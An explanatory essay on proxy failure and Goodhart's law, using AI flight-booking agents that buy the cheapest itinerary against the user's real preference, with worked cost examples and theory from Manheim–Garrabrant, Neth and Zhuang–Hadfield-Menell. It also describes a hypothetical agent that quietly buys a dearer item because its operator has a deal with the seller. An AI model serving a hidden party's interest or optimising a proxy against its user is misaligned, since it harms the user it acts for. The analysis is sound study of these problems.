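# When an AI agent optimises the stated criterion instead of what the user wants: the case of the cheapest flight

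## What the user says and what the user wants

An AI booking agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that takes a travel request in ordinary words, searches for options and sometimes buys one. The request is short and many itineraries are possible, so the agent needs a rule for choosing among them. That rule can lead to a bad booking even when the agent gets every fact right.

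Suppose a user in Berlin types "book me the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday". The agent sorts the search results by price and buys the cheapest, for €84. The trip starts on Friday afternoon and takes nineteen hours, including a night in an airport. It uses separate tickets on two airlines, so the second airline has no duty to rebook the user if the first flight runs late. The fare excludes the user's bag, which costs another €40. The search also found a four-hour nonstop flight for €139, bag included. After paying for the bag, the user saves €15 but travels for fifteen hours longer. The user would readily have chosen the nonstop if they had seen both options.

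And yet the agent followed the request. The two-ticket trip was the cheapest on Friday, and it stays the cheapest after the bag fee.

The *stated criterion* is the measure the user names in the request, here the lowest price. The *underlying preference* is how the user would rank the options if fully informed about them, including everything the request left out. This ranking is hypothetical, so the agent can't observe it directly. The user may not be able to state it when typing the request either, because few people have a settled view on overnight waits between separate tickets until they see one in their own itinerary.

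A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that the agent optimises in place of the underlying preference. In the Lisbon case the proxy is the fare, which comes almost directly from the stated criterion. But a proxy can also differ from the stated criterion. If a user asks for "a good flight" without naming anything measurable, the agent might fall back on the shortest duration.

*Proxy failure* happens when the agent passes over an option the user would have preferred for one that scores better on the proxy. If the nineteen-hour trip had been the only one with seats left, buying it would have been bad luck, not a proxy failure. A student with €130 in the bank and nothing to do until Saturday might prefer the long trip even with both options available, which would make it a good booking. Identifying a proxy failure therefore requires knowing the alternatives and the user's preferences as well as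 the itinerary.

### Where Goodhart's law comes from

The general pattern takes its name from an episode in British monetary policy. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, was studying the demand for money, meaning how much money people and firms choose to hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable. In his memoir of the period, *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart recalls that the Bank used this result as one argument for dropping its direct limits on bank lending. The Bank reasoned that if the relationship held, it could use interest rates to control the money supply without those limits.

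The relationship broke down within about two years of the new policy's introduction in 1971. Broad money, a measure that counts interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could account for. Goodhart attributes much of this to the banks, which were now free to compete for deposits. They offered such high rates that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it straight back, which swelled the measure. He was most struck that such relationships became unreliable in most of the developed world between 1972 and 1974, and that the worst breakdown was almost always in the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

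Goodhart turned this into a joke for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. According to a bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the event, his paper *Problems of Monetary Management* was the first to mention "Goodhart's law". In its usual wording, the law is that a regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart calls it a "jocular footnote" and finds it slightly odd that his public reputation rests on it.

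The version most people now quote came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her paper on the inspection of British universities, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was drawing on Keith Hoskin, who had written much the same in a book chapter the year before.

Her sentence is catchier than Goodhart's but claims more, since he said only that regularities "tend" to collapse. A post on the Back of Mind newsletter, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, objects that the catchy version can't be right as a general rule. It adds that Goodhart is a poor authority to cite against targets, since he advised on the 1989 New Zealand law that began modern inflation targeting. That seems fair, and the weaker claim, that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it, is the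 more useful one for flights. Price is still informative, since the cheaper of two similar nonstop flights is nearly always the better buy.

The Lisbon case also differs from Goodhart's in how the measure fails. His banks and borrowers changed their behaviour when the policy changed. No airline has to react to the user in Berlin for the booking to go wrong. The agent only has to sort a list and take the extreme end of it, where the itineraries that are cheap *because* something is wrong with them tend to collect. (Later writers separate four mechanisms behind the law, of which this is one.)

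### Why people name only one criterion

It would be odd to blame the user for the wording, because writing down the whole preference would take longer than booking the flight by hand. They would have to specify a maximum travel time, a rule about overnight waits, a view on separate tickets, the size of the bag, the latest acceptable arrival and roughly how many euros each of these is worth.

The user can also check "cheapest" in a few seconds by comparing €84 with the other prices on the page, whereas "reasonable" leaves the helper to decide what counts.

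A single criterion usually works when the helper is a person. If a user asks a friend for the cheapest flight to Lisbon, the friend will probably say that there is one for €84 but it's dreadful, and ask whether €139 is all right. The friend knows what a night in an airport is like and may know that the user has plans for Saturday, so the user doesn't have to include any of that in the request.

The law has long allowed for a gap between what people tell an agent to do and what they want. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, compare software agents with human agents in the legal sense, who act on behalf of a principal. A human agent has the authority that the principal spells out and also *implied authority*, which covers whatever the agent "reasonably understands" the task to need. In one of their examples, the principal wants a document sent overnight, for at most $100, to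 arrive by 10 a.m. The agent finds the US Postal Service at $75 and UPS at $95, and picks UPS because of recent trouble with the mail. UPS costs more, but the choice would still likely count as reasonable and authorised. An agent who spent $150, however, might have to pay the $50 over the limit personally.

A human helper fills the gaps with judgement, and has a reason to be careful about it. It is less clear how much of this applies to software. Riedl and Desai treat the short request as a case of what computer scientists call *incomplete objective specification*, an objective that doesn't rule out everything the user would object to. They also argue that training language models to follow instructions makes them better at inferring the missing parts. This is a reason not to take the Lisbon agent as typical, because a modern model has been trained on many complaints about long layovers and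 won't necessarily sort flights by price alone.

But an agent that knows what travellers generally dislike may still not know what this traveller wants, and this traveller might be the student with €130. Unusual circumstances make the inference harder still. Riedl and Desai, who mention a real shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 including taxes and fees, ask whether an agent should pay a much higher price for eggs after an outbreak of bird flu or leave the user without a staple food. They also point out that the legal penalties that discipline a human agent don't apply to software.

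### Other ways to end up with the wrong flight

A traveller stuck in an airport overnight knows that the booking was bad but not why. Proxy failure is one possible cause, and it is easy to confuse with faults that need quite different fixes.

The agent may simply get a fact wrong, for example by misreading a fare or searching for the wrong Friday. The Business Times' *Last to board* (2026), an article republished from the news outlet Tech in Asia, describes such an error by Tara, the assistant of the Indian travel site Ixigo. The reporter asked for a trip to Mumbai covering the first two days of a named conference, and Tara offered flights a week too early. The error was about the conference dates, not a subtle preference. Ixigo's co-chief executive said that Tara should have found the dates, and that the company had restricted which sources it could search.

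Bag fees are a borderline case. An agent that forgets a bag the user mentioned has made an error, but one that compares fares without bags when the user said only "cheapest" has chosen a poor proxy.

The agent may also fail to find the lowest price. In November 2026 a journalist for the travel magazine Afar asked Google's Gemini agent, which operates websites by clicking through them, for a nonstop flight from any Washington-area airport to Cancún, with fixed dates and bag rules. The agent took 21 minutes to find a JetBlue flight at $767. The journalist gave the same parameters to AI Mode, the question-and-answer version of Google's search, which returned a flight that cost $138 less, with a link to the fare, in under ten seconds. Meta's agent Muse found the same lower fare in three minutes.

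If the aim was a low price, as the article assumes, the Gemini agent did badly by the user's own standard. The journalist had already specified a nonstop flight and a bag, so the result can be explained without an unstated preference. However, this was one journalist's trial of one route, with a single reported attempt per tool. Fares also change, and the cheaper one may not have been on sale throughout the 21 minutes. The trial shows that an agent can miss a much lower price, but it provides very little evidence of how often that happens or which product is best.

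The agent may also be working for someone else, which Riedl and Desai call the loyalty problem. In their hypothetical, a user wants an item for less than $500, and the agent finds it at $425 and at $450. It buys the $450 one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the user's limit, and the user may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would break a legal duty. Riedl and Desai worry about software in particular because the company deploying an agent can give it hidden instructions, which commonly take priority in models over what the user types.

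Real cases are hard for outsiders to establish. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Hotel Search Listings With Continue On Google* reports one user's complaint that a Google pop-up offering a room through Expedia at $170 covered the hotel's own rate of $158. The site's writer had not seen the new design, and even if the screenshots are accurate, they don't show whether the pop-up was placed there deliberately or by mistake.

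One can tell these faults apart by checking whether the agent had its facts right, whether a lower price was available elsewhere, and whether anyone other than the user gained from the choice. In the Lisbon booking, the agent read the page correctly, found the lowest price and had no side deal with the airlines, but the user would still swap the ticket for another on the same list. Better reading or stricter loyalty would not change that booking, and a wider search would change it only if it found a cheaper flight, which might suit the user even less.

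### What booking agents can do in late 2026

By late 2026, AI tools routinely search for and compare flights, but they still rarely buy one without a person at the last step. Sood's *Google is turning AI Mode into an all-in-one travel agent* (2026) reports that AI Mode tracks fares in more than 180 countries and has added hotel booking in the US. Travellers still buy flight tickets on an airline's or booking platform's site, however, according to TTG Italia's *Google AI, tre nuovi modi per confrontare e prenotare hotel e voli*. Southwest's ChatGPT plugin works similarly, according to Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*. Other tools go further. In the Afar trial, the Gemini agent filled in the passenger form and asked before paying, and Muse offered to take passport details and handle payment through Stripe. The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard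 complete live agentic flight booking* reports a live booking in which an agent searched, paid and issued the ticket once the customer had approved the flight and the amount, though this appears to be the companies' own account of a demonstration. Ixigo is testing end-to-end booking internally and won't release it until it is sure of the precision, according to The Business Times. Demand looks low so far. Afar cites a Skift survey in which 2 percent of leisure travellers were willing to let an autonomous agent book a ticket.

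## Checking whether the cheapest option is the wanted one

The two flights from Berlin showed a bad booking. To judge a booking, the agent also has to weigh travel time and risk against money, which is easier to show with a slightly larger example. Suppose a user in New York with a bag to check sends the same request, and the search finds three itineraries to Lisbon. The example is invented, including the prices and the risk.

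| | Flight A | Flight B | Flight C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fare | $240 | $350 | $480 |
| Bag fee | $60 | $40 | included |
| Total price | $300 | $390 | $480 |
| Travel time | 19 hours | 13 hours | 7 hours |
| Tickets | two, on separate airlines | one, with a connection | one, nonstop |
| Risk | 10% chance of losing $400 | none counted | none counted |
| Full cost, with an hour worth *v* dollars | 340 + 19*v* | 390 + 13*v* | 480 + 7*v* |
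| Full cost at $30 an hour | $910 | $780 | $690 |

These three itineraries are the agent's *choice set*, the options it has found and can choose from. The *total price* is the fare plus every charge this user will have to pay, here only the bag fee. The *full cost* is the total price plus the money value, to this user, of time, risk and inconvenience. Flight A is risky because it is on separate tickets, so if the first flight is late, the user has to pay $400 for a new seat. A 10 percent chance of that is an expected loss of $40.

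The best flight depends on *v*. A and B have the same full cost when 340 + 19*v* = 390 + 13*v*, which gives *v* = $8.33. B and C have the same full cost when 390 + 13*v* = 480 + 7*v*, which gives *v* = $15. So A is best for someone who values an hour at less than $8.33, B between $8.33 and $15, and C above $15. *Regret* is the full cost of the chosen option minus that of the best option available. For a user who values an hour at $30, the regret of choosing A is $910 − $690 = $220, nearly three-quarters of what the ticket and bag cost.

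A is still $90 cheaper than B with bags included, and $50 cheaper after adding the $40 expected loss. If the user's time is worth $30 an hour, A is a bad booking mostly because of the nineteen hours, which no airline includes in its price.

Although the risk adds only $40, it affects which flight can be the best choice. Without it, all three flights would have a full cost of $585 with time valued at $15 an hour, and B would not be the single best choice at any value of time.

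The formula is crude. It treats every hour alike, although an hour on an airport floor at 3 a.m. is surely worse than an hour watching a film on the plane. It also uses the average loss from a missed connection, which understates how much that loss matters to a user who can't spare $400. Correcting either flaw would make A look worse, although A might be better than the formula suggests for a user who sleeps well anywhere.

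### What an hour of travel is worth

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to put a dollar value on passengers' time because its rules can lengthen or shorten their trips. *Treatment of Time*, a chapter of the FAA's 2024 guide to economic values for investment and regulatory decisions, gives a value of $36.10 an hour for personal trips by air, with a range of $31.00 to $46.50, and $63.20 an hour for business trips. These figures are in 2015 dollars, so the equivalents today would be higher.

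Other published figures are similar. A guide from the National Academies values an hour in flight at $34.90 for leisure travellers and $51.00 for business travellers. Airlines for America, the US airlines' trade association, assumes $47 an hour when estimating the cost of delays. This is close enough to the FAA's $47.10 average for all air travel that it may be the same number rather than independent evidence.

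All of these are well above $15, so flight C is the better choice at each of them. The regret from choosing A is $232 at $31 an hour, the bottom of the FAA's range for personal trips, and $293 at $36.10.

However, the FAA's number is an average for judging regulations, and it doesn't take into account what this user thinks their time is worth. The FAA values an hour of long-distance ground travel at 70 percent of median hourly household income, or $19.00. Its figure for air travel is 1.9 times that. Someone with a low income or a free weekend could easily value an hour at far less than the average.

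The FAA's lowest value for personal travel is $13.60 an hour, for local trips on the ground. A user who values airport hours at that rate should take B, which beats C by about $8 and A by about $32. A is the right choice only for someone who values an hour at less than a quarter of the FAA's figure for personal air travel. Some people do, such as the student with €130, but an agent that knows nothing about the user shouldn't assume that this user does.

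### How often travellers take the cheapest flight

We can also check the proxy by looking at what people buy when they can see the whole list. Mottini and Acuna-Agost worked at Amadeus, which runs a booking network connecting airlines and travel agencies. For *Deep Choice Model Using Pointer Networks for Airline Itinerary Prediction* (2018), they matched bookings to search logs, so they knew which flight each of 33,951 users had bought and which alternatives had been on the screen. Each list had 1 to 50 itineraries, with the cheapest first.

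They wanted to predict the choice with a neural network, and included two simple rules for comparison. The rule "the user takes the first flight on the list", which they label "cheapest", was right in 16.4 percent of cases, and "the user takes the shortest flight" was right in 15.4 percent. The neural network was right in 25.3 percent, and a standard statistical model of choice in 21.2 percent.

Roughly five times in six, the traveller bought something other than the first and cheapest flight. This somewhat overstates how often people turn down the lowest price, because when several flights tied for cheapest, only the first counted as a match. A traveller who bought the second at the same price was counted as a miss. Matching searches to bookings was also imperfect, since they happened at different times and their records weren't directly linked.

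A bigger problem with applying the number to a booking agent is that these travellers hadn't asked anyone for the cheapest flight. People who type "cheapest" presumably care more about price than a travel agency's average customer, and employers may have paid for some of the trips in the data. The data also covers only medium-haul round trips in European markets. And a traveller who paid €2 more for a better departure time counts the same as one who paid €200 more for a nonstop, so the 16.4 percent doesn't measure how much travellers would regret being given the cheapest flight.

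Still, this is decent evidence against using the lowest price as a default when the user has named no criterion. It isn't evidence that price is an especially bad guide, because even the best model in the comparison picked the wrong flight three times in four. Choosing a single flight for a stranger seems hard whatever the rule. A short list is much easier to get right, since the same model's top five included the right flight in 66.3 percent of cases.

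### Four ways a low price can mislead

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that could explain why price tracks what travellers want fairly well on most lists of flights but fails for the cheapest flight on one. In their setup, a decision-maker who can't directly observe a goal, *G*, selects options using a proxy, *M*. The decision-maker accepts only options for which *M* reaches some threshold, and raising the threshold means optimising harder. For a booking agent, *G* would be a low full cost and *M* a low price. An agent that buys the cheapest flight has raised the threshold until only one option is left.

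*Regressional* failure comes from noise. In the simplest model, *M* equals *G* plus a random error. An option with a very high *M* probably has both a fairly high *G* and a large error in its favour. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most basic of the four and say that no inexact measure can avoid it.

In travel, the lowest quote is low partly because of error. Suppose ten flights all really cost $300, but each quote is off by a random amount because the site stored the price some time ago or missed a small charge. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $20, the lowest of the ten quotes will on average be about $31 too low. A user who picks it should therefore expect to pay more than the quoted price, even though the quotes are right on average.

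*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an overview of problems for agents that are part of the world they act on, describes the usual remedy, which is for the agent to pull each estimate towards the typical value, and pull harder when the estimate is noisy. If true prices on a route vary by about $40 and the errors by about $20, a quote $100 below average suggests a true price about $80 below. When all quotes are equally noisy, this correction gives the user a more accurate idea of the price but leaves the order of the list, and so the choice of flight, unchanged. It can change the choice when one site's quotes are less reliable than another's.

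*Extremal* failure is closer to what happened in the Lisbon booking. The proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range, but optimisation pushes the choice out of that range. Suppose the search had also found three more nonstops, each seven hours long with the bag included, at $560, $640 and $720. At $30 an hour the list would look like this:

| Total price | $300 (A) | $390 (B) | $480 (C) | $560 | $640 | $720 |
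|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cost | $910 | $780 | $690 | $770 | $850 | $930 |

From $720 down to $480, each dollar off the price is a dollar off the full cost. Below $480, the full cost rises as the price falls, and the cheapest flight on the list is almost as bad as the most expensive. Someone who tested the agent only on lists of nonstop flights would conclude that sorting by price works perfectly. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the failure may not show up at all while optimisation is weak.

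Manheim and Garrabrant further divide the extremal case into two versions. In the first, the model is too simple. For example, a designer might learn from ordinary bookings that slightly cheaper flights are slightly slower, and fit a straight line to a relationship that curves at the lowest prices. In the second, options beyond some point differ in kind, which they call a *change in regime*. Separate tickets look like an example, because below a certain price the user loses all of the airline's protection. More data from ordinary bookings would help the designer fit the curve but would not cover separate tickets.

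*Causal* failure happens only when an agent does more than choose among options. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain, which fails because umbrellas go together with rain but don't cause it.

Suppose low fares on a route usually reflect weak demand, so cheap flights tend to be half empty, and a user has come to like them partly for that reason. An agent that can change the trip may be able to lower the fare another way, such as by giving up the right to a refund, which leaves the plane as full as before. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a cruder version in which the decision-maker changes the measurement. An agent that leaves the bag out of the search form lowers the quoted price of flight A from $300 to $240, but the user still pays $300 in total after adding the bag at the airport.

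*Adversarial* failure involves another party with its own goals. If sellers learn that agents sort by fare alone, the airline behind flight B can cut its fare from $350 to $230 and raise its bag fee from $40 to $160. B then tops the list, although the user still pays $390. At $30 an hour, this user would be better off with B than with A, but only by luck. When the decision-maker's own incentive produces the gaming, Manheim and Garrabrant call it a cobra effect, after the supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. A booking agent offers such an incentive with every purchase. Evidence is needed to show whether sellers respond this way, and the answer mainly affects which price to compare.

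The distinction matters because the fixes differ. An agent that only picks from a list is exposed to regressional and extremal failure. It becomes exposed to causal failure once it can split tickets, move dates or drop extras. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the failures tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial as optimisation gets stronger. That is a rough generalisation, and a three-line list of flights can produce extremal failure without causal failure first. But their warning that solving one doesn't solve the rest seems right, since an agent with perfectly accurate quotes would still buy flight A.

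### Is leaving something out really Goodhart's law?

One could object that this case doesn't need any of this theory. The user cared about hours, but the agent's measure didn't include them, so the agent ignored them. On this view, the instruction was incomplete, and calling the problem Goodhart's law makes it sound deeper than it is.

The objection has some support in Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of a Goodhart effect, in which optimisation makes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy collapse. The original list of three flights had no such relationship to begin with. With time valued at $30 an hour, the order by price is exactly the reverse of the order by full cost.

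In a comment on Kaj_Sotala's *nostalgebraist: Recursive Goodhart's Law* (2020), a post on the forum LessWrong, Manheim writes that when the true goal is unclear or incoherent, the problem "isn't really Goodhart". His example is a child with one dollar in a sweet shop who wants everything and will be unhappy with any purchase. The New York user isn't in that position, since they would choose C without much trouble on seeing the table. Manheim also says in the same thread that the gaming of a measure is hard to separate from a badly specified goal, so he doesn't offer a clear boundary either.

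The philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives the best reason not to treat omission as a separate, shallower problem. Neth distinguishes a *subset proxy*, which counts some of the things that matter and ignores the rest, from a *correlated proxy*, which measures something else that usually goes along with them. Price is a subset proxy for full cost.

The paper builds on a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the world has several features. Each feature has a lowest possible level, and increasing it uses up limited resources. Maximising a proxy that includes only some of the features pushes all the others to their lowest level. This is because, as long as an omitted feature is above its minimum, the score can still be raised by reducing that feature a little and using the freed resources to increase one that the proxy includes.

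For flights, this means that if an itinerary still includes a comfort that costs money to provide, a cheaper itinerary without it is possible. An agent that searches for the lowest price will therefore tend to select against the things the user didn't mention. Neth explains why correlations vanish under optimisation in the same way, so omission and Goodhart's law are much more closely related than the objection assumes.

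Driving the ignored features down isn't always harmful, and Neth adds two conditions under which it is. Under *Minimal Balance*, the best possible outcome has at least one ignored feature above its minimum, so maximising the proxy can't reach it. Under *Actual Balance*, some ignored feature is already above its minimum, and any outcome with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present one, so maximising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing would.

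Suppose, for example, that true value is *x* + *y*, where neither can be below zero and limited resources require 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. The best outcome has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Maximising *x* alone gives *x* ≈ 4.25 and *y* = 0, for a total of 4.25. This is well below the total of 6 for someone who started with 3 of each, but slightly above the total of 4 for someone who started with 2 of each.

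The user who values an hour at $30 fits the first condition, because their best flight isn't the slowest one. It is less clear that they fit the second, because a user with no ticket might well prefer flight A to staying at home. In that case the agent has improved on the starting point but still made a poor choice. Neth calls the gap between the best outcome and the one the proxy selects *ideal proxy loss*, which in the Lisbon case is the $220 regret. He also notes that finding out the true preference is worth paying for as long as it costs less than the loss. At $30 an hour, a one-minute question costs the user 50 cents.

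The model doesn't fit flights exactly. It assumes that features can be traded off smoothly, but a real list of flights has gaps between the options. Its results also concern the long run, with no uncertainty or strategic behaviour. The cheapest flight is sometimes a good nonstop that leaves on an unpopular day, and the mathematics doesn't imply that the cheapest of three itineraries is the worst in every other way, although flight A is.

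The list of six flights also shows that the label makes little difference. In that list, price tracks full cost among the nonstops but stops tracking it at the low end, so the strict definition applies. Yet the agent makes the same mistake and buys the same ticket as it did from the list of three. It would be odd to call this a different kind of failure because the page listed three more flights.

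Optimising for price does worse than chance here. An agent that picked from the six flights at random, ignoring price as well as time, would get an average full cost of about $822, while the agent that picks the cheapest gets $910. If the only problem were what the criterion leaves out, one would expect the second agent to do about as well as chance on the things it ignored. It does worse on them, and the loss outweighs the saving on the fare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the law *strong* when too much optimisation harms the goal and *weak* when it is merely useless. The paper's results are about limits under heavy optimisation, so the comparison is loose, but here optimising over only six flights is enough to do harm.

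Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that, without a mathematical description of the gaps in an objective, one can't distinguish harmless gaps from those that will cause failure under strong optimisation. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a limit on how hard it optimises. Whether or not that is right for AI training, a booking agent is in a better position, because search results usually show travel times and ticket types next to the price, so the agent can check much of what the price leaves out.

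So the objection is right that the strict definition doesn't cover every case of omission. "Proxy failure", the term Neth also prefers, covers them all and avoids the argument.

### When minimising price is safe

Choosing the lowest price is safe when the options are alike in everything else the user cares about, because ranking them by price then gives the same order as ranking them by the user's overall preference. The four nonstops between $480 and $720 meet this condition if the user doesn't mind which airline they fly or when they leave.

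The cheapest flight can be the right choice even when the flights differ in more than price. It is right if it is at least as good as the others in every respect, or if its drawbacks matter less to the user than the money saved. This second condition has to hold against each alternative separately. Suppose flight A is the cheapest. It saves $90 compared with B but takes six hours longer and adds $40 of expected loss, so it is better than B only if the user values an hour at less than $8.33. It saves $180 compared with C but takes twelve hours longer, with the same $40 of expected loss, so it is better than C only if an hour is worth less than $11.67. Flight A is therefore the right choice only if the user values an hour at less than $8.33, the lower of the two figures.

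An agent can check whether the cheapest option is likely to be what the user wants before it knows anything about them. It lists how the other options differ from the cheapest and works out how little the user would have to care about those differences for the cheapest to be best. If hardly anyone cares that little, the agent shouldn't buy on price alone. Flight A fails this check because it is best only for someone who values their time at less than $8.33 an hour, and published averages are above $30. If the break-even had been $200 an hour, the agent could have bought the cheapest flight with little worry about the extra travel time.

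The agent can only check for differences it knows about. For example, two nonstops at $480 and $500 may look identical in the search results, even though the cheaper one lands after the last train into the city.

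## Estimating how much a wider search makes matters worse

An agent can compare far more flights than a person would. Skift's *The High Cost of Infinite Search* (June 2026) describes how Kiruba Shankar, founder of an insurance technology company, used the coding agent Claude Code to search the Etihad Airways website for one ticket. The agent pulled 881,076 fare options, covering every date in a month-long range, every stopover and every combination across four routes. An ordinary trip takes ten to twenty searches, according to the article.

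A longer list never leads to a worse booking if the agent ranks flights by full cost without error, because every flight on the shorter list is still available. An agent that ranks by a proxy will switch to a new flight that scores better than the old winner, and that flight may have a higher full cost. How often this happens depends on how the proxy and the full cost are related among the flights that score best on the proxy.

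### When the user still gains

In the simplest case, each option's proxy score and its value to the user both follow a normal distribution, and the two correlate at 0.5. If both are measured in standard deviations from the average, an option that scores 1 on the proxy is worth 0.5 to the user on average. The best proxy score among ten random options averages 1.54, so the user gains 0.77 on average. If the agent could rank options directly by the user's preference, the user would gain 1.54 on average.

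| Options compared | Gain from choosing by the proxy | Gain available | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 3.24 | 1.62 |
| 881,076 | 2.42 | 4.84 | 2.42 |

If the standard deviation of full cost on a route is $100, searching a thousand options instead of ten saves the user another $85 on average. But average regret rises from $77 to $162, because the best flight on the list improves by more than the chosen one does. Someone who judged the agent by regret alone would wrongly conclude that the wider search had harmed the user.

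The returns also fall quickly. Going from a thousand options to 881,076 adds only about $80, and even that is probably too high, because the calculation treats the fares as independent draws and many of Shankar's fares must have been near-duplicates, such as the same connection a day later. A better proxy helps more than a longer list here. With a correlation of 0.9, the best of twenty options gains 1.68 standard deviations, slightly more than the best of a thousand at 0.5.

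These are averages, so a wider search can still leave a particular user with a worse flight. But as long as the distributions are normal and the correlation is positive, it can't make users worse off on average.

### When each saving costs more than it is worth

Suppose instead that the agent is searching for the New York user who values an hour at $30. It first looks only at nonstops and picks flight C, then includes connections and picks flight B, and finally includes separate tickets and picks flight A. Each wider search finds a flight $90 cheaper, but the full cost rises from $690 to $780 to $910.

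So a wider search by price makes matters worse if each dollar saved brings more than a dollar of extra time, risk and inconvenience. The step from C to B costs this user $2 for every dollar saved, and the step from B to A, which also adds the risk of a missed connection, costs about $2.44. For someone who values an hour at $5, both steps are improvements, because the full cost falls from $515 to $455 to $435.

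The same calculation with a normal distribution applies when the drawbacks outweigh the savings. Suppose savings have a standard deviation of $100 and each dollar saved brings drawbacks worth $1.50 on average. The cheapest of ten options then saves the user $154 but brings drawbacks worth $231, a net loss of $77. The cheapest of a thousand saves $324 but brings drawbacks worth $486, a net loss of $162. These losses are the same size as the earlier gains, so an agent can't tell from the number of options whether searching further will help. It needs at least a rough estimate of the drawbacks of cheaper flights.

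### Goals that compete for the same resources

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when this kind of loss has no limit. Neth builds on their model, in which the attributes a person cares about compete for limited resources. The person gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of those attributes.

If the robot settles on a final state, the omitted attributes all end up at their minimum, which need not be harmful. The paper's main theorem gives the condition for unlimited damage in terms of the set of feasible states with at least a given level of utility. If this set is bounded (strictly, compact) at every level, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. Conversely, if the set is unbounded at some level, there is an incomplete proxy that the robot can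 push to its limit while utility keeps returning to that level.

In outline, the proof starts from the good-enough state with the highest proxy score. From there, the robot can still raise the score by giving up a little of an attribute the proxy omits, so the highest score overall must lie outside the good-enough states. A robot that keeps optimising therefore has to leave them.

Diminishing returns are the main reason the set is bounded. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as roughly the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. They treat the set as bounded if sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows and the way the attributes combine meets some technical requirements.

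They illustrate the model with a content recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If none can go below zero, optimising a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement leads to about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. A platform that began with 3 each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being would start at 18, and its utility could rise at first but would end up at 14.1.

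A booking agent resembles this robot only loosely, because it picks from a finite list of flights and doesn't produce them. When it passes over a nonstop for a slow connection, it frees no resources, and neither flight changes. The airlines made those trade-offs when they set their schedules and fares, and some of the flights they sell are both slow and expensive. The loss also can't exceed the gap between the best and worst itineraries on the list. In the earlier list of six flights that gap is $240, so no choice could leave this user more than $240 worse off than flight C would.

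The theorem fits this case better as the search widens. Ten results might include no wait longer than five hours, but a search over every stopover will include the longest connection on sale. Widening the search therefore lowers the minimum that the theorem depends on. An agent that joins separate tickets also produces itineraries, in a sense, including some that no airline would sell as a single trip.

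### Two remedies and what they need

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies, one of which is to forbid the robot from changing anything the proxy leaves out. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility, because nothing else has changed.

For flights, this would mean choosing a reference flight and accepting a cheaper one only if it matches the reference in everything but price. Starting from the $560 nonstop, the agent could switch to flight C but not to B. But a user with no ticket has no natural reference, so somebody has to pick one. The agent must also know what to hold fixed, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this is hard when the list of things that matter is long and partly unknown.

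Their other remedy is to let the person revise the proxy as the robot works. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the robot could destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny improvement in its score, and the person's safest move would be to switch it off immediately. They rule this out by assuming an efficient robot, which reduces an omitted attribute only when that frees resources for the proxy. The person can then name the attributes they are currently most sensitive to, and small improvements in that proxy are guaranteed to make them better off. As their sensitivities change, they name new attributes. In theory, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state if each new proxy covers the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity and the robot holds everything else fixed.

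The revisions only work if the robot doesn't change the world faster than the person can react. A booking agent easily meets this requirement while it is only searching. It can compare 881,076 fares without buying a ticket, so the user has time to say that nineteen hours is too long. Once the agent pays, it may be too late to revise.

### How large the errors can get

In the normal case, the effect of a wider search depended on the sign of the correlation. With other distributions, a positive correlation doesn't guarantee that a wider search helps. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the simple model described earlier, in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. They show that the result of heavy selection depends on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. Most of their results assume that the error is independent of the goal.

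When the goal value lies between 0 and 1 and the errors follow an exponential distribution, stricter selection raises the expected goal value until it levels off. If the errors instead follow a power law, where huge errors are rare but not negligible, the expected goal value rises at first and then falls back to the average for a randomly picked option. This happens because the goal value can add at most 1 to an option's score, so an enormous score must come almost entirely from error, which carries no information about the goal value.

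Faulty price data can do the same to a flight search. Suppose one quote in 100,000 is wrong, such as a fare with a digit missing. A list of ten contains such a quote about once in 10,000 searches, so the fault hardly matters. A list of 881,076 contains about nine, and an agent that sorts by price will almost certainly put one at the top. If the fault is unrelated to the quality of the flight, the agent has in effect picked a flight at random.

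El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rough rule for thick-tailed errors, under which safely selecting the top 1 percent requires a correlation of about 0.99995 between the measure and the goal. An agent choosing one fare out of 881,076 would need a correlation within a trillionth of 1. No real proxy comes close to that, so the rule is more useful as a warning than as a test.

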